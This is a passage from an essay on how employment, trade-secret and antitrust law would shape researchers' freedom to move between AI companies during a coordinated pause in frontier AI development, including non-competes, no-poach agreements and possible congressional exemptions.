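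Union activity at AI companies has gone furthest at DeepMind in London. But if the unions there win their ballot, British law would only require the company to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, not over which projects people work on. British strikes must also relate mainly to workers' own jobs, including the duties they have to perform. Staff could perhaps strike over an order to do particular work, but probably not to slow down the whole industry. In the United States, some Google employees have belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union since 2021, but the union can't make the company bargain with it on behalf of researchers.

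### Leaving for a rival

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has also rejected those signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so neither could use a non-compete to stop its researchers there from leaving for a competitor during a pause in AI development.

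British courts enforce non-competes that are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some of its London staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. During that time a researcher does no frontier work for anyone, so the clause slows the field slightly as well as protecting Google. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a researcher bound for a full year would start her new job two generations out of date.

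Non-compete clauses reduce movement between employers but don't stop it. Michigan accidentally began to enforce them in 1985, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in 2009 that its inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in comparable states. The effect was larger for inventors whose skills were specific to their employer or to a narrow field, as the skills of a pretraining specialist might be.

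California employers rely more on trade secret law, which lets people take their general skills to a new employer but not their old employer's secrets. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left for a company that became part of Uber. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong, but she let xAI revise it.

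A researcher who knows that a training method failed at her old company can steer her new team away from it without mentioning why, and unlike downloading files, this leaves no record. Her knowledge may be a trade secret, but her old employer would struggle to prove she had used it. California courts also won't bar someone from a job just because she would find it hard to forget what she knows. A company that paused development could stop former staff from copying its code, but it couldn't expect the courts to protect much of what its researchers had learned.

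### Why companies can't agree not to hire each other's staff

If the law won't stop researchers from moving to a competitor, companies that slow down together might want to agree not to recruit each other's staff. Silicon Valley companies have made such agreements before. On September 24, 2010, the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to approach each other's employees. The companies settled the same day and promised to stop.

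The executives had taken these agreements seriously. When Steve Jobs of Apple complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had contacted one of his engineers, Google fired the recruiter. Employees could still apply for jobs at the other companies, but without unexpected offers they had less idea what they were worth and less reason to ask for a rise. About 64,000 employees sued over lost pay. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled with them for $415 million in 2015, or about $6,500 per employee before legal fees.

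US competition law treats a plain no-poach agreement much like a price-fixing agreement, so a court won't usually ask whether it had good effects. The Justice Department has said since 2016 that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. Courts are more lenient if a hiring restriction is a necessary part of a larger, legitimate collaboration, such as a joint research project. AI companies could argue that their restriction was part of a joint slowdown, but an agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly may itself be illegal.

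Good intentions would be a poor antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei seems to see a similar difficulty. He called some forms of coordination between AI companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

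An act of Congress could protect the companies much more than a letter from the Justice Department saying that it didn't intend to sue them. State prosecutors and the researchers themselves could still sue after such a letter, and in the earlier case the employees' lawsuit cost the companies the most. An act could protect them from all of these lawsuits. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It has given companies a defence against competition claims when they cooperate under a government-approved plan, and the government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate.

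An antitrust exemption for a joint pause in training would not automatically cover hiring, so Congress would have to decide separately whether to restrict researchers' movement between companies. Congress could also order a slowdown, and the companies would then not need an agreement with each other.

A company can decide on its own not to recruit from a rival that has paused. That decision becomes legally risky when it depends on an understanding that the rival won't recruit from it either.

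### Free movement during a slowdown

The argument for restricting hiring is that researchers who leave a paused company take its methods with them and could help a rival push past the danger that caused the pause. A narrow rule might apply only to people doing capability work, end when the pause ended, and require the old employer to keep paying them. In the invented company, 221 extra researchers left during a year-long pause. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of $1.2 million each, paying all of them to sit out a year would cost about $265 million, which is a small sum for a frontier AI company but not for a start-up.

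Staff also get much of their influence from being free to change employers. A manager would have less reason to listen to a researcher if every major competitor had promised not to hire her. If other frontier AI companies had agreed not to take OpenAI's staff, its firing of three safety researchers in October could have ended their careers in the field, and their former colleagues would have noticed. Any restriction would at least need exceptions for people the company dismisses and for those moving to safety work.

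Hiring limits would also be hardest to get for a company that paused alone. It would be the most likely to lose researchers, but its rivals would have no reason to agree not to hire them. Rivals might agree as part of a joint pause, but researchers would then have little reason to move between the paused companies, and companies outside the agreement could still hire them.

A restriction would help most in an uneven slowdown, where one company stopped pretraining entirely while its partners only cut back. The partners could then attract its staff by offering them the remaining frontier work. The companies could avoid most of that problem by agreeing on equal limits, without taking away anyone's freedom to leave.
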